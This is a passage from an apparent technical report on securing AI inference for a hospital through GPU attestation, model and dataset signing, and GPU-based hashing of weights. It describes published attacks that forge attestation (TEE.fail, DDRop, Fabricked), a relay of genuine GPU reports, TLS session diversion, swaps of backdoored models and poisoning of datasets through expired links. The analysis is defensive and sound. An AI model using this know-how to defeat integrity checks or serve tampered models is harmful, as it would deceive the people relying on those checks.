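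The reports also omit location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points this out about NVIDIA's attestation, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of attestation for confidential virtual machines. The omission becomes important once attackers with access to the hardware can forge a report.

### Two genuine reports can come from different machines

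Suppose a dishonest operator owns two servers. Server A runs the hospital's virtual machine next to a GPU with confidential mode off. Server B has a GPU with confidential mode on. When the hospital sends a nonce, the operator forwards it to server B and returns that GPU's report with server A's quote. Both reports are genuine and new, but the hospital's data would go to an unprotected GPU.

The nonce can't prevent this, because it shows when the GPU signed the report, not which virtual machine was using the GPU. Something has to tie the two reports together, most obviously the software inside the virtual machine, which communicates with the GPU directly and can require a report from the one it is about to use. *PAL\*M* requires the virtual machine to obtain an attestation token from the GPU for this purpose.

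The software must then pass the result to the hospital in a form that the operator can't alter. In *C8s*, the GPU's evidence is part of a combined report for each server, and a central service checks it alongside the CPU's measurement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) goes further and embeds the NVIDIA report and details of the server in the user-data field of the TDX quote. Intel's signature then covers both, so the operator can't substitute another GPU report. Intel (2026) also sells a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in a single workflow. It supports the H100 and B200, with one GPU or several.

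All these designs rely on the CPU's quote as evidence that the measured software in the virtual machine has checked its GPU. If someone has forged the quote, the GPU report embedded in it could have come from anywhere.

The hospital must also know that its network connection ends inside the machine it has attested. Some services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the client verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems'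 Contrast.

A user might never notice the diversion. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how the false endpoint can read the request, forward it to the genuine service and return the genuine answer. A clinician would receive a normal discharge note, and the attacker would have a copy of everything that went into it. The paper adds that existing protections may require changes to TLS or to the application, or another layer of encryption around the data. The hospital runs its own service and could add such a layer, but this would be harder for a company with millions of users on unmodified web browsers.

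### EnclaveX and the cluster administrator

Even if both reports were accurate, they would not protect against a Kubernetes administrator with access to the virtual machine, because the measurements cover how the machine started, and it started correctly. Schambach and colleagues' system, EnclaveX, therefore attests the application separately.

For the hospital, the process would work like this:

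1. The hospital writes a policy stating which measurements it accepts and which secrets each application may receive. It attests EnclaveX's configuration and attestation service, which runs in a TEE of its own, and submits the policy.
2. When a confidential virtual machine is created, the service receives an addition to the policy containing that machine's identifier.
3. The virtual machine starts. The hardware measures the firmware, and the firmware in turn measures the operating system, including a special module in its kernel.
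4. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPUs. The system sends the reports from the virtual machine and the GPUs to the attestation service.
5. The service checks the reports, issues a signing key and marks the machine and its GPUs as attested. A second copy of the virtual machine can't then claim the same identity.
6. The module hashes the running application, signs the digest and sends it to the service.
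7. The service compares the digest with the policy and, if it matches, sends the application its decryption keys.

An administrator who opens a command line gets no keys from the service and, with memory dumps disabled, can't simply copy them out of the application's memory.

This second protection is weaker than it sounds because the tests ran applications in a mode that relied on the virtual machine's memory encryption and added none of its own. That encryption keeps out the host but not other software inside the same virtual machine. Only the operating system's configuration therefore keeps the administrator out of the application, and a kernel flaw could let the administrator in. The advantage of EnclaveX is that it doesn't need special processor features. Earlier systems used AMD's hardware privilege levels to isolate individual programs inside AMD's confidential virtual machines, whereas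 the EnclaveX module should also work on Intel TDX and Arm's equivalent.

The module measures the application and not the model, so its digest of a general-purpose loader still doesn't identify the weights.

Schambach and colleagues did not test the full attestation chain, although they write that their validation included it. Their Intel server was a pre-production machine whose quotes led to a different root key, so Intel's library could not verify them and the test skipped that step. The verifying software recognised only some of the H200's measurements and ignored the rest. The researchers also installed the module's signing key by hand, although in normal use the module would receive it after attestation. The application they attested did nothing except exit. The experiment shows that checking an application adds little time, but not that the complete chain would reject a false machine.

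### Stolen keys and borrowed GPUs

Everything so far assumes that only Intel's own software can use the keys that certify a quote. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such a key from a fully updated server (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The attacker needs control of the server's software, which the threat model already assumes, and physical access to its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

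The weakness came from a trade-off in the design of server processors. Intel's SGX originally protected up to 512 MB of memory on personal computers. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel adopted simpler, deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and, with enough care, work out secrets from them. The change also removed protection against altering memory or replaying its old contents.

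The stolen key was a provisioning certification key, which sits above the attestation keys in Intel's chain. Chuang and colleagues could use it to certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for machines that had no protection. Intel's verification still gave these quotes its best status, "UpToDate". They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a recent feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because that feature doesn't stop someone from reading the memory bus.

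The researchers took a real attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to steal a key from an NVIDIA GPU. This worked because the GPU's report was not bound to a particular virtual machine, and because their forged quote let them replace the genuine software that should have checked the GPU. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running with no TEE protection.

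### A valid report for the wrong model

A forged quote could defeat an otherwise careful scheme for identifying models. Suppose a hospital requires the quote's user-data field to contain the digest of its fine-tuned model. The operator could load a backdoored copy on an ordinary GPU, write the correct digest in the field, sign the quote with a stolen key and add a report from a real confidential GPU elsewhere.

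The hospital's key service would find that Intel's certificates are valid, the server has current updates, the virtual machine matches its reference values, the GPU is genuine and the model digest is correct. It would then release the decryption keys. The operator could read the patient notes and the hospital's weights, and the clinicians would receive answers from the wrong model.

The SHA-256 digest still identifies the correct file, but the operator has attached it to a computation that never used that file. A stronger hash or a better signature on the model would not prevent this, because the operator can copy whatever value the hospital expects.

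EnclaveX would have the same problem. An attacker could send forged reports to its attestation service, receive a signing key and use it to approve any application. The attacker might also forge the evidence that the hospital uses to check the attestation service before submitting its policy. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can carry out "physical attacks such as memory probing", but exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from patterns like those in encrypted memory traffic. TEE.fail combines physical probing with this kind of inference, so the design gives the hospital no clear assurance against it.

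### Forgeries that need no stolen key

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found another way to forge attestation evidence. They built a device from $159 of parts that sits between a server and a memory module and drops selected writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts correctly, and nothing in the memory shows how recent it is. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

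On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine they controlled and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. When their virtual machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module produced a valid report containing the false measurement. TEE.fail could in principle be detected if a stolen key appeared somewhere it did not belong, but in this attack no key leaves the machine.

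In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also read the memory of other customers' virtual machines. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks tampering between virtual machines, but it doesn't prevent attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they own. An operator could therefore still start a rogue virtual machine and pass it off as the hospital's.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to actively interfere with the DDR5 memory in current cloud servers. Its predecessor, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, but worked only on the older DDR4.

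Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. AMD's processors route memory traffic through an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which the operator's start-up firmware helps to configure. *Fabricked* (2026) showed that malicious firmware could misdirect writes to corrupt the table that protects confidential virtual machines. An attacker could then forge attestation reports or run a victim's virtual machine in debug mode. The researchers told AMD in August 2025. The attack was publicly disclosed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

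The vendor can at least fix a software flaw like this, and the customer can check that the fix is installed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on this type of flaw, lists firmware updates from November and December 2025 for four series of EPYC processors. For each series, it gives the minimum version number that a patched server should show in its attestation report. The hospital can add these numbers to its policy and refuse any server without the update.

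Such a policy needs regular review. In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same internal network, which diverted the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device. It again allowed a malicious hypervisor to read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL*, a separate attack, lets privileged host software recover data from a confidential virtual machine by exploiting data left in an AMD processor's cache. It does not forge reports, but the data it recovers could include keys.

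### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute that TEE.fail works. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Their position has some merit, because they had published these limits before the attacks appeared and a processor can't easily protect a whole server from someone who can tamper with its hardware.

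Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His argument is strongest when customers buy confidential computing because they distrust the operator, who owns the building and employs the technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that attackers could tamper with servers during delivery and that authorities could compel access.

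NVIDIA's threat model also includes an attacker who taps the link between the CPU and the GPU, while Intel's and AMD's exclude one who taps the memory modules in the same server. Since the GPU's attestation depends on the CPU's, the combined system is protected only against attacks that the narrower threat model covers.

Existing processors are unlikely to get a full fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine. Intel (2025) recommends its stronger integrity mode against attacks such as Battering RAM, but DDRop later showed that this mode still allows forged measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, which now protects the quoting enclave, and concentrate on TDX. Moving the signing keys out of SGX might make them harder to steal, but it would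 not by itself fix memory encryption that accepts old data.

### Proving where the server is

The remaining defence is to keep attackers away from the hardware and give customers some evidence of this. Intel advises customers to understand how the servers they rely on are physically protected. Operators can show which platform certificates belong to servers they control. The hospital could then accept quotes only from a list of processors in a particular data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and location checks, and say several blockchain projects are already introducing them.

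The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* requires a virtual machine to keep sending its attestation from the same internet address. This makes it harder to move a copied disk to another site, but it is a weak location check because an address identifies a network connection, not a particular processor.

*Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek and colleagues, ties attestation more firmly to a physical server. The design combines the virtual machine's attestation with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that keeps its own keys and measurements, and checks that both come from the same chassis. An attacker who has stolen an Intel key and runs a fake machine at home would also need matching evidence from a server in a recognised data centre. The researchers argue that the design stops relay attacks, including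 one that mixes genuine evidence from different machines.

Large cloud providers already supply parts of this evidence. Microsoft's attestation service issues signed tokens for machines on Azure, and Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud (Rezabek et al., 2026). Rezabek et al. assume the provider can be trusted to protect the hardware and issue correct certificates, but not with access to the customer's data.

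A list of approved processors or a proof of location would let the hospital reject forgeries from a stranger's server, including those that use the borrowed GPU, if the evidence binds the GPU to the same machine. Neither check would detect an interposer fitted by a technician inside the approved data centre, because the server would still be on the list and in the right building. To prevent that, the hospital has to rely on the operator's locks, staff checks and inspections.

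## Signatures on models and datasets, and what they establish

Attestation covers the machine but not the weights, so the hospital has to identify its model by the developer's signature. A large model is awkward to sign because it is a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB. The hospital's 140 GB base model would come as seven weight files, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the model.

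In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), under which the developer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files that don't belong together, such as this year's weights and last year's tokenizer. Signing a single archive would prevent that, but correcting one line of the configuration would then mean hashing and distributing the whole 140 GB archive again.

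### From a folder to a signed list

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works with models of any type and size. If the developer of the hospital's base model used it, the signing program would:

1. hash every file in the folder and list each file's name with its digest;
2. put this list, the manifest, into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software;
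3. sign the statement and wrap the statement and signature in one envelope;
4. add what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and save everything in a small file beside the model.

The table shows what the statement might contain, with invented and shortened digests.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement type | in-toto statement, version 1 |
| Subject | base-model-70b, SHA-256 7c1e…a904 |
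| Predicate type | model signature, version 1.0 |
| Predicate, file 1 | config.json, SHA-256 b85d…13f6 |
| Predicate, file 2 | tokenizer.json, SHA-256 02aa…e7c1 |
| Predicate, file 3 | weights-1-of-7.safetensors, SHA-256 f930…5b28 |
| Predicate, files 4 to 9 | the other six weight files, each with its digest |

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the subject as the artifacts that a statement applies to. The predicate holds the claim about them. Descriptions of OMS disagree about which part holds the file list. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* puts the files in the subject. The official documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, puts them in the predicate, and the GitHub user ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, describes the subject as a root digest for the whole model. The table follows these last two, which fit together. A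 root digest is also convenient because other records can then refer to all nine files by one short value.

When the hospital downloads the model, its software first checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a small IBM model, deleting its configuration file and checking the model again. The check failed even though the weights were unchanged.

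The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. The signing program skips Git's own files by default and lets the signer exclude others. Excluding a README does little harm, but some models come with code that runs when the model loads. If the signer left that code out, an attacker could change it without invalidating the signature. The hospital should therefore refuse to load any file that the manifest doesn't list.

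### Whose key is it?

The hospital still has to confirm that the signing key belongs to the developer. OMS accepts a bare public key, a company's own certificates or certificates from a public authority. With all three, the developer must store a private key for years without losing or leaking it. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an account.

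An employee of the developer first logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training job can use its own identity on a supported platform instead. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log.

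The log entry has a timestamp, so a hospital that downloads the model a year later can confirm that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid, even though the certificate has since expired.

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, so it can prove that an entry is present without sending the whole log. Suppose the log is the four-block tree from the first section, with a published root of 88, and the hospital wants to confirm that it contains the entry 45. The log supplies two digests, D4 (94) and D12 (82). The hospital hashes 45 to get 85, combines 85 with 94 to get 46, and combines 82 with 46 to get 88, which matches the root. For a log with a billion entries, a proof needs about 30 digests.

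The log mainly helps the developer. An attacker who breaks into the developer's account can sign a backdoored model, and the hospital's check will succeed. But the attacker has to leave a public entry under the developer's name, which the developer can find if somebody is watching the log. Red Hat advises signers to monitor it for their own identity and describes Sigstore's monitoring tool as still in development.

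The log does not seem to rule out split-view attacks, in which different users get different versions of a model, although Google argues that it makes them impossible. An attacker who controls the signing account can sign and log two versions, and both will pass verification. Anyone who compares the entries will see the discrepancy, but a hospital checking its own download has no particular reason to look for a second entry.

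The hospital also has to know which identity to expect. The Sigstore check takes the signer's identity and the identity provider as inputs, and it fails if either is wrong. IBM's *Signature verification* gives an IBM email address and IBM's login service for the Granite models. If the hospital copied these details from a counterfeit model page, the counterfeiter could supply a different identity and the check would pass. The hospital should get them from the developer's website or a contract.

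### How somebody made the model

The signed claims discussed so far state that certain files have certain digests. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, describes two other kinds: claims about a model's provenance, and claims about its properties, such as its score on a particular test. Each claim is made "as attested by identity A", so its value depends on whether the user trusts A.

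The usual format for provenance comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines for securing the steps between source code and finished software. A SLSA provenance record describes how a builder, the system that ran the process, produced an artifact. For the hospital's fine-tuned model, the record could identify the training service, the script, the base model's root digest and the digest of the patient notes. A reviewer could then check whether the wrong export of the notes was used by comparing its digest with the approved one.

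In SLSA, the record is meant to let users check that an artifact was built as expected and to let others rebuild it. Rebuilding is a strong test for ordinary software because anyone can compare the result with the published file, but it works poorly for models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that training is hard to reproduce because it involves random processes and hardware-specific optimisations. A hospital could rarely afford to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model anyway, so it has to trust that the builder recorded the process accurately.

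The tools are also less developed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a separate project that generates SLSA provenance for models. The project supports only GitHub Actions and Google Cloud, which are services for running automated jobs, and many developers train their models elsewhere.

An attacker might remove a provenance record instead of forging one. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, proposes keeping the model's signature independent of its other records, so that people can add test results or security scans later without breaking it. But this also means the signature would remain valid if somebody deleted the provenance record. The hospital's policy therefore has to reject any model without a provenance record from a named signer.

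CoSAI recommends signing a model both at the end of training and at publication, because a malicious insider could alter the weights in between. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. A signature made only at publication would certify such changes as genuine. A signature made right after training still can't reveal tampering during training, and Google states that its guarantee assumes a trustworthy training system.

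### Which models carry signatures

NVIDIA has the most established practice of signing models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software, just before publishing them. The company describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Llama 3.1 70B as its example, a model the same size as the hospital's. Meta made Llama, but NVIDIA signed this copy. A successful check therefore shows that NVIDIA published it, and the hospital has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta. Users who follow the instructions also download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the same site that supplies the model, so an attacker who controlled the site could replace the model, signature and certificate together. The hospital should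 confirm the certificate once through another channel and then keep its own copy.

Google helped write the OMS software and tested it on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, which removes one of the main obstacles to signing. But the hub both confirms the uploader's identity and creates the signature, so an intruder with enough control of the hub could sign as any publisher. Developers can avoid this weakness by signing their models before uploading them.

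The hospital is more likely to use Hugging Face, which hosts over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets. People who publish there can sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository, with GPG, a long-established program. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* says the company added signing partly for its enterprise customers. Without signing, anyone able to push changes to a repository could put another person's name on them. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* says a commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a key on the author's profile.

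The badge is harder to check independently. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that Git's verification command gave different results from the website because some authors' public keys were not available to download. Without those keys, users have to rely on the website's badge, which gives little assurance if somebody has compromised the website.

According to ralphbean, Hugging Face did not sign models itself in late 2025, although the OMS project planned to work with the company on signing. Developers can still add their own OMS signatures, as IBM does for Granite. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The October 2025 release of the signing software was labeled "alpha", and Red Hat offers its version as a technology preview.

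The hospital can therefore expect a signature on a model that NVIDIA publishes in NGC, but shouldn't count on one elsewhere. If a model is unsigned, the hospital can test the files and then sign them itself. Its signature would expose any later change, but not a swap made before the first download. A scheme that ralphbean outlines for companies would suit the hospital even when the developer has signed the model. A security team checks the incoming model and adds its own signature, a quality team adds signed test results, and the production server rejects any model that lacks either the security team's signature or the signed test results.

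### Datasets are harder

An OMS manifest can already list datasets, so the hospital could sign a fixed export of patient notes in the same way as a model. So far, though, the work has focused on models. Google describes datasets as a future extension, and CoSAI says its approach will apply to them once the software is ready.

Signatures establish less when a dataset combines several sources. Suppose three clinics each sign an export of their notes, and the hospital's data team merges the exports, removes duplicates and shuffles the result. The merged file matches none of the digests the clinics signed. The team can sign it, but that signature shows only who merged the data. A provenance record could list the three original digests as inputs, but a reviewer would need the originals and the merging script to confirm that nobody had added a fourth source. Gan and Ghodsi instead attach a digest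 to each data point, so their system can check individual items even when a training batch mixes data from several providers.

Datasets also change more often than models. If one patient withdraws permission and the team deletes four notes, it has to issue a new manifest and signature. The old export still has a valid signature, so anyone who kept a copy can load it without an error.

A dataset for training an image model may be only a list of web links with captions, with each user downloading the images separately. The publisher's signature then covers the links but not the images. Gan and Ghodsi report that Carlini and colleagues found that this allows poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. If a website owner lets a domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The list hasn't changed, so its signature is still valid, but anyone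 who downloads the images after the swap gets the attacker's instead of the originals.

The publisher can defend against this by storing the digest of each image next to its link. Users would then discard any image that doesn't match. However, a website that merely resizes or recompresses its pictures will also cause mismatches, so the usable collection will shrink over time. Digests also don't help if the image was already malicious when the publisher made the list. Distributing the images themselves would avoid broken links, but not every publisher has the right to do so.

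Later work also checks individual items instead of the list. Gan and Ghodsi, for example, use a digest for each data point, which works only if somebody computed the digests before the attacker changed the data. Another possibility is the record format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which attaches a signed manifest to a file and can list as "ingredients" the earlier files from which that file was made.

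C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits distributed in compressed form, as an example. The manifest for the uncompressed data can name the compressed file as an ingredient, and because the compression is lossless, a user can check one against the other. C2PA also suggests tracing data back to a signature from the device that captured it, such as a camera. For models, it says that signatures help protect against backdoors inserted after signing.

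If the original image behind an expired link had a C2PA manifest, the attacker's replacement could not carry a valid signature from the same camera or photographer. This protects the downloader only if they know which signer to expect and reject images without that signature. Such a rule would probably exclude most of a large collection of old web images. It is more practical for a hospital that controls its own scanners and record systems.

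CoSAI also considered C2PA for encoding model manifests, but concluded that it offers more than a model signature needs and recommends OMS instead. An organisation could use C2PA for its source data and OMS for the model, and connect the two with a provenance record. CoSAI expects organisations to decide which sources of data and models they trust and to enforce that choice, for example by rejecting a model whose signed records show that it was trained on untrusted data.

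### When the check passes anyway

A valid signature proves that somebody with access to a particular private key signed these exact bytes. With Sigstore, it also shows which account obtained the certificate and when the signature entered the log. Signing stops a model hub from changing files without detection, if the user knows the right signer and always checks the signature. CoSAI goes further and argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. A hub could still cause harm without altering anything the developer signed.

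An attacker could serve an old version of a model that still has a valid signature. The NGC documentation refers to a release of Llama 3.1 70B tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that it corrects a fault in how the model calls other software. NVIDIA signs each version separately, so if an attacker supplied an earlier release with its original signature, every digest would match and the signer would be correct. The signature doesn't expire when a better version appears, and NVIDIA describes the version number as optional metadata. The log's timestamp shows how old the signature is, but not whether the developer has since replaced the model.

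To prevent such a replay, the hospital needs up-to-date information from outside the model's folder. It could keep a list of approved root digests and remove a version's digest as soon as the developer withdraws that version, similar to the minimum firmware version in its attestation policy. For patient data, the list should contain only the latest export's digest, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring back notes from patients who have withdrawn permission.

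An attacker who steals the developer's signing key can sign new files. If the developer used one long-lived key, the hospital may not be able to tell the attacker's signatures from earlier genuine ones, since the attacker can write any date in the file. The developer would then have to replace the key and sign its models again. With Sigstore, an attacker needs to take over an account or an automated job, and Sigstore's log records when each signature appeared. If the developer can establish when the break-in began, the hospital can keep trusting earlier signatures and reject later ones.

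In other cases the key is safe but the signer has no authority over the content. The people behind the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it from their own account, and the signature would have been valid. Similarly, a company could sign a collection of medical notes that it had no right to use. The signature would identify the company and make later changes to the notes detectable, but it would not show where the notes came from or whether the patients had given permission. Content signed by its true author can also be harmful.

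CoSAI therefore recommends that users decide whether they trust the signer before checking the files, and then apply any other rules in their policy, such as a ban on models in the pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program opens them. It advises checking the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory, since somebody could alter the stored copy in the meantime. For the hospital, the second check means hashing 140 GB every time a server starts.

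## Hashing weights and data in GPU memory

At published speeds, a CPU would need between 25 seconds and seven minutes to hash the hospital's 140 GB model. Gan and Ghodsi report hashing times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 GB in their tests. At that speed, about 0.33 GB per second, the hospital's model would take seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each, one after another, which works out to 50 to 100 seconds for 140 GB. Khuong (2020) gives a peak of 5.5 GB per second for BLAKE3, a newer hash function designed for parallel processing, which would cut the time to about 25 seconds.

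The hospital could accept such a wait on a server that restarts once a month. The delay would be more of a nuisance for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, or for anyone who wants to repeat the check while the model is running.

Hashing on the CPU has other problems besides speed. The CPU hashes the file in its own memory and then sends the weights to the GPU, so the check will miss any change an attacker makes in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-time-of-use gap. CPU hashing also conflicts with GPUDirect Storage, an NVIDIA technology that moves data from disk to GPU memory without going through CPU memory. To hash the data, the CPU would have to load it into its own memory first, which is slower.

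Sentry avoids both problems by hashing the weights on the GPU after they arrive, so any earlier change to them, whether on disk, in CPU memory or on the PCIe link, alters the digest.

### One thread for each block

A GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. A sequential hash can't be split across them, so Gan and Ghodsi use the Merkle tree described in the first section. They split the work between two GPU programs.

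In the first program, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes and writes the digest to the GPU's main memory. The second program combines the digests. A group of up to 512 threads takes 1,024 digests, and each thread hashes one neighbouring pair. Half the threads then hash the results in pairs, then a quarter, until the group has a single digest. The intermediate results stay in shared memory, which is small, fast and accessible only to this group. The second program runs again on the groups' outputs until one digest remains.

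The first run of the second program would reduce the digests of the hospital's 17 million blocks to 16,690, the next run to 17 and the third to one.

A developer can sign a model this way as soon as training ends, while the weights are still on the GPU. Sentry puts the digest in a Sigstore payload, then hashes and signs the payload on the GPU. Signing takes about 9 milliseconds if the payload holds a single digest. To sign on the GPU, Sentry copies the developer's private key into GPU memory. The operator of a rented GPU without confidential mode could read the key, so a developer should sign this way only on trusted hardware or with a short-lived key.

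### Reading a scattered model

PyTorch, which many developers use to build and run models, stores each layer's weights together in GPU memory but puts the layers wherever there is room. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing the scattered layers.

The coalesced method copies every layer into one continuous area and hashes that. It is simple, but it needs enough free memory for a second copy of the model. The per-layer method builds a separate tree for each layer and combines the roots. The in-place method leaves the weights where they are and gives the threads a lookup table with the start and length of each thread's block.

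| Model | Layers | Size (MB) | Extra memory, coalesced (MB) | Extra memory, per-layer (MB) | Extra memory, in-place (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 932 | 270 | 270 | 2 | 4 |
| BERT | 199 | 538 | 538 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT2 | 149 | 1,077 | 1,077 | 8 | 6 |
| VGG19 | 38 | 1,077 | 1,077 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT2-XL | 581 | 8,623 | 8,623 | 54 | 54 |

In-place hashing was usually the fastest method and one of the two that used the least memory. If its memory use grew in proportion to model size, the hospital's model would need less than 1 GB extra. Per-layer hashing was usually the slowest because each layer has less work to divide among the threads. It took longer on ResNet152 than on VGG19, which has more than twice as many parameters but far fewer layers.

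Per-layer digests can still be worth the time. If the hospital fine-tunes only the last few layers, an auditor can compare the other layers' digests with the base model's and confirm that those layers have not changed. The payload grows from 558 bytes to as much as 294 KB, which is negligible compared with the size of the model.

The three methods divide the weights into blocks differently. The coalesced method lets a block run from the end of one layer into the start of the next, while the in-place method ends each layer with a shorter block. The same model usually has a different digest under each method, so the signer and the user have to agree on which method to use.

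For the same reason, the hospital can't compare a Sentry digest with the file digests in an OMS signature. OMS covers files on disk, including the configuration and tokenizer, while Sentry covers the weights in GPU memory. Sentry's published algorithms hash the contents of each layer but not its name or shape. The hospital would need both checks, plus a trusted record that the two digests belong to the same model.

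Gan and Ghodsi tested models that fit on one GPU, but the hospital's model would run on eight. Serving software often splits individual layers across GPUs, so no single GPU holds the blocks that the developer hashed. The developer would then have to sign digests for that particular split, or the hospital would have to check the whole model once and sign the eight parts itself.

### How much faster the GPU is

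Gan and Ghodsi's main tests compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory to a 64-core AMD Threadripper running hashlib, Python's standard hashing library. In-place Merkle hashing was 11 to 269 times faster on the A6000 than on the CPU, with the smallest gain for GPT2 with SHA-256 and the largest for GPT2-XL with SHA3, another standard hash function. SHA-256 gained less because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Across all three methods, SHA-256 was 1.1 to 30 times faster on the A6000. An A100, a data-centre GPU with faster memory, reached a 52-fold speedup on GPT2-XL.

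The comparison overstates the GPU's advantage because the CPU hashed each model sequentially, which limited it to one core at a time. A CPU can also build a Merkle tree, with each core hashing different blocks. If 64 cores shared the work perfectly, the CPU would be about twice as fast as the A6000 at the GPU's best SHA-256 result, but the GPU would still be about four times as fast as the CPU with SHA3. Real programs don't scale perfectly, but much of the reported gain probably comes from replacing a sequential hash with a tree, which doesn't require a GPU.

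The absolute speed is more useful for planning than the speedup. If the 26-second CPU time and the 269-fold gain come from the same test, the A6000 hashed GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 GB per second. Reading the weights from disk would then take far longer than checking them. For a hospital that starts its server once a month, the main benefit of GPU hashing would be closing the gap between when the weights are checked and when they are used.

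### Adding digests instead of pairing them

A Merkle tree suits a model because the weights have a fixed order. Training software usually shuffles the examples before each pass through the dataset, so a tree built over the shuffled data would have a different root every time.

For datasets, Sentry uses lattice hashing, which adds digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. It splits each digest into *n* components of *d* bits and adds the digests component by component, discarding anything that overflows:

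LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ), with each component taken modulo 2ᵈ

Here *h* is an ordinary hash function, and M₁ to Mₖ are the items in the set. Because the hashes are added together, the order of the items doesn't affect the total. An item can also be added or removed without hashing the others again. The method is named after a mathematical problem that its security depends on, which concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

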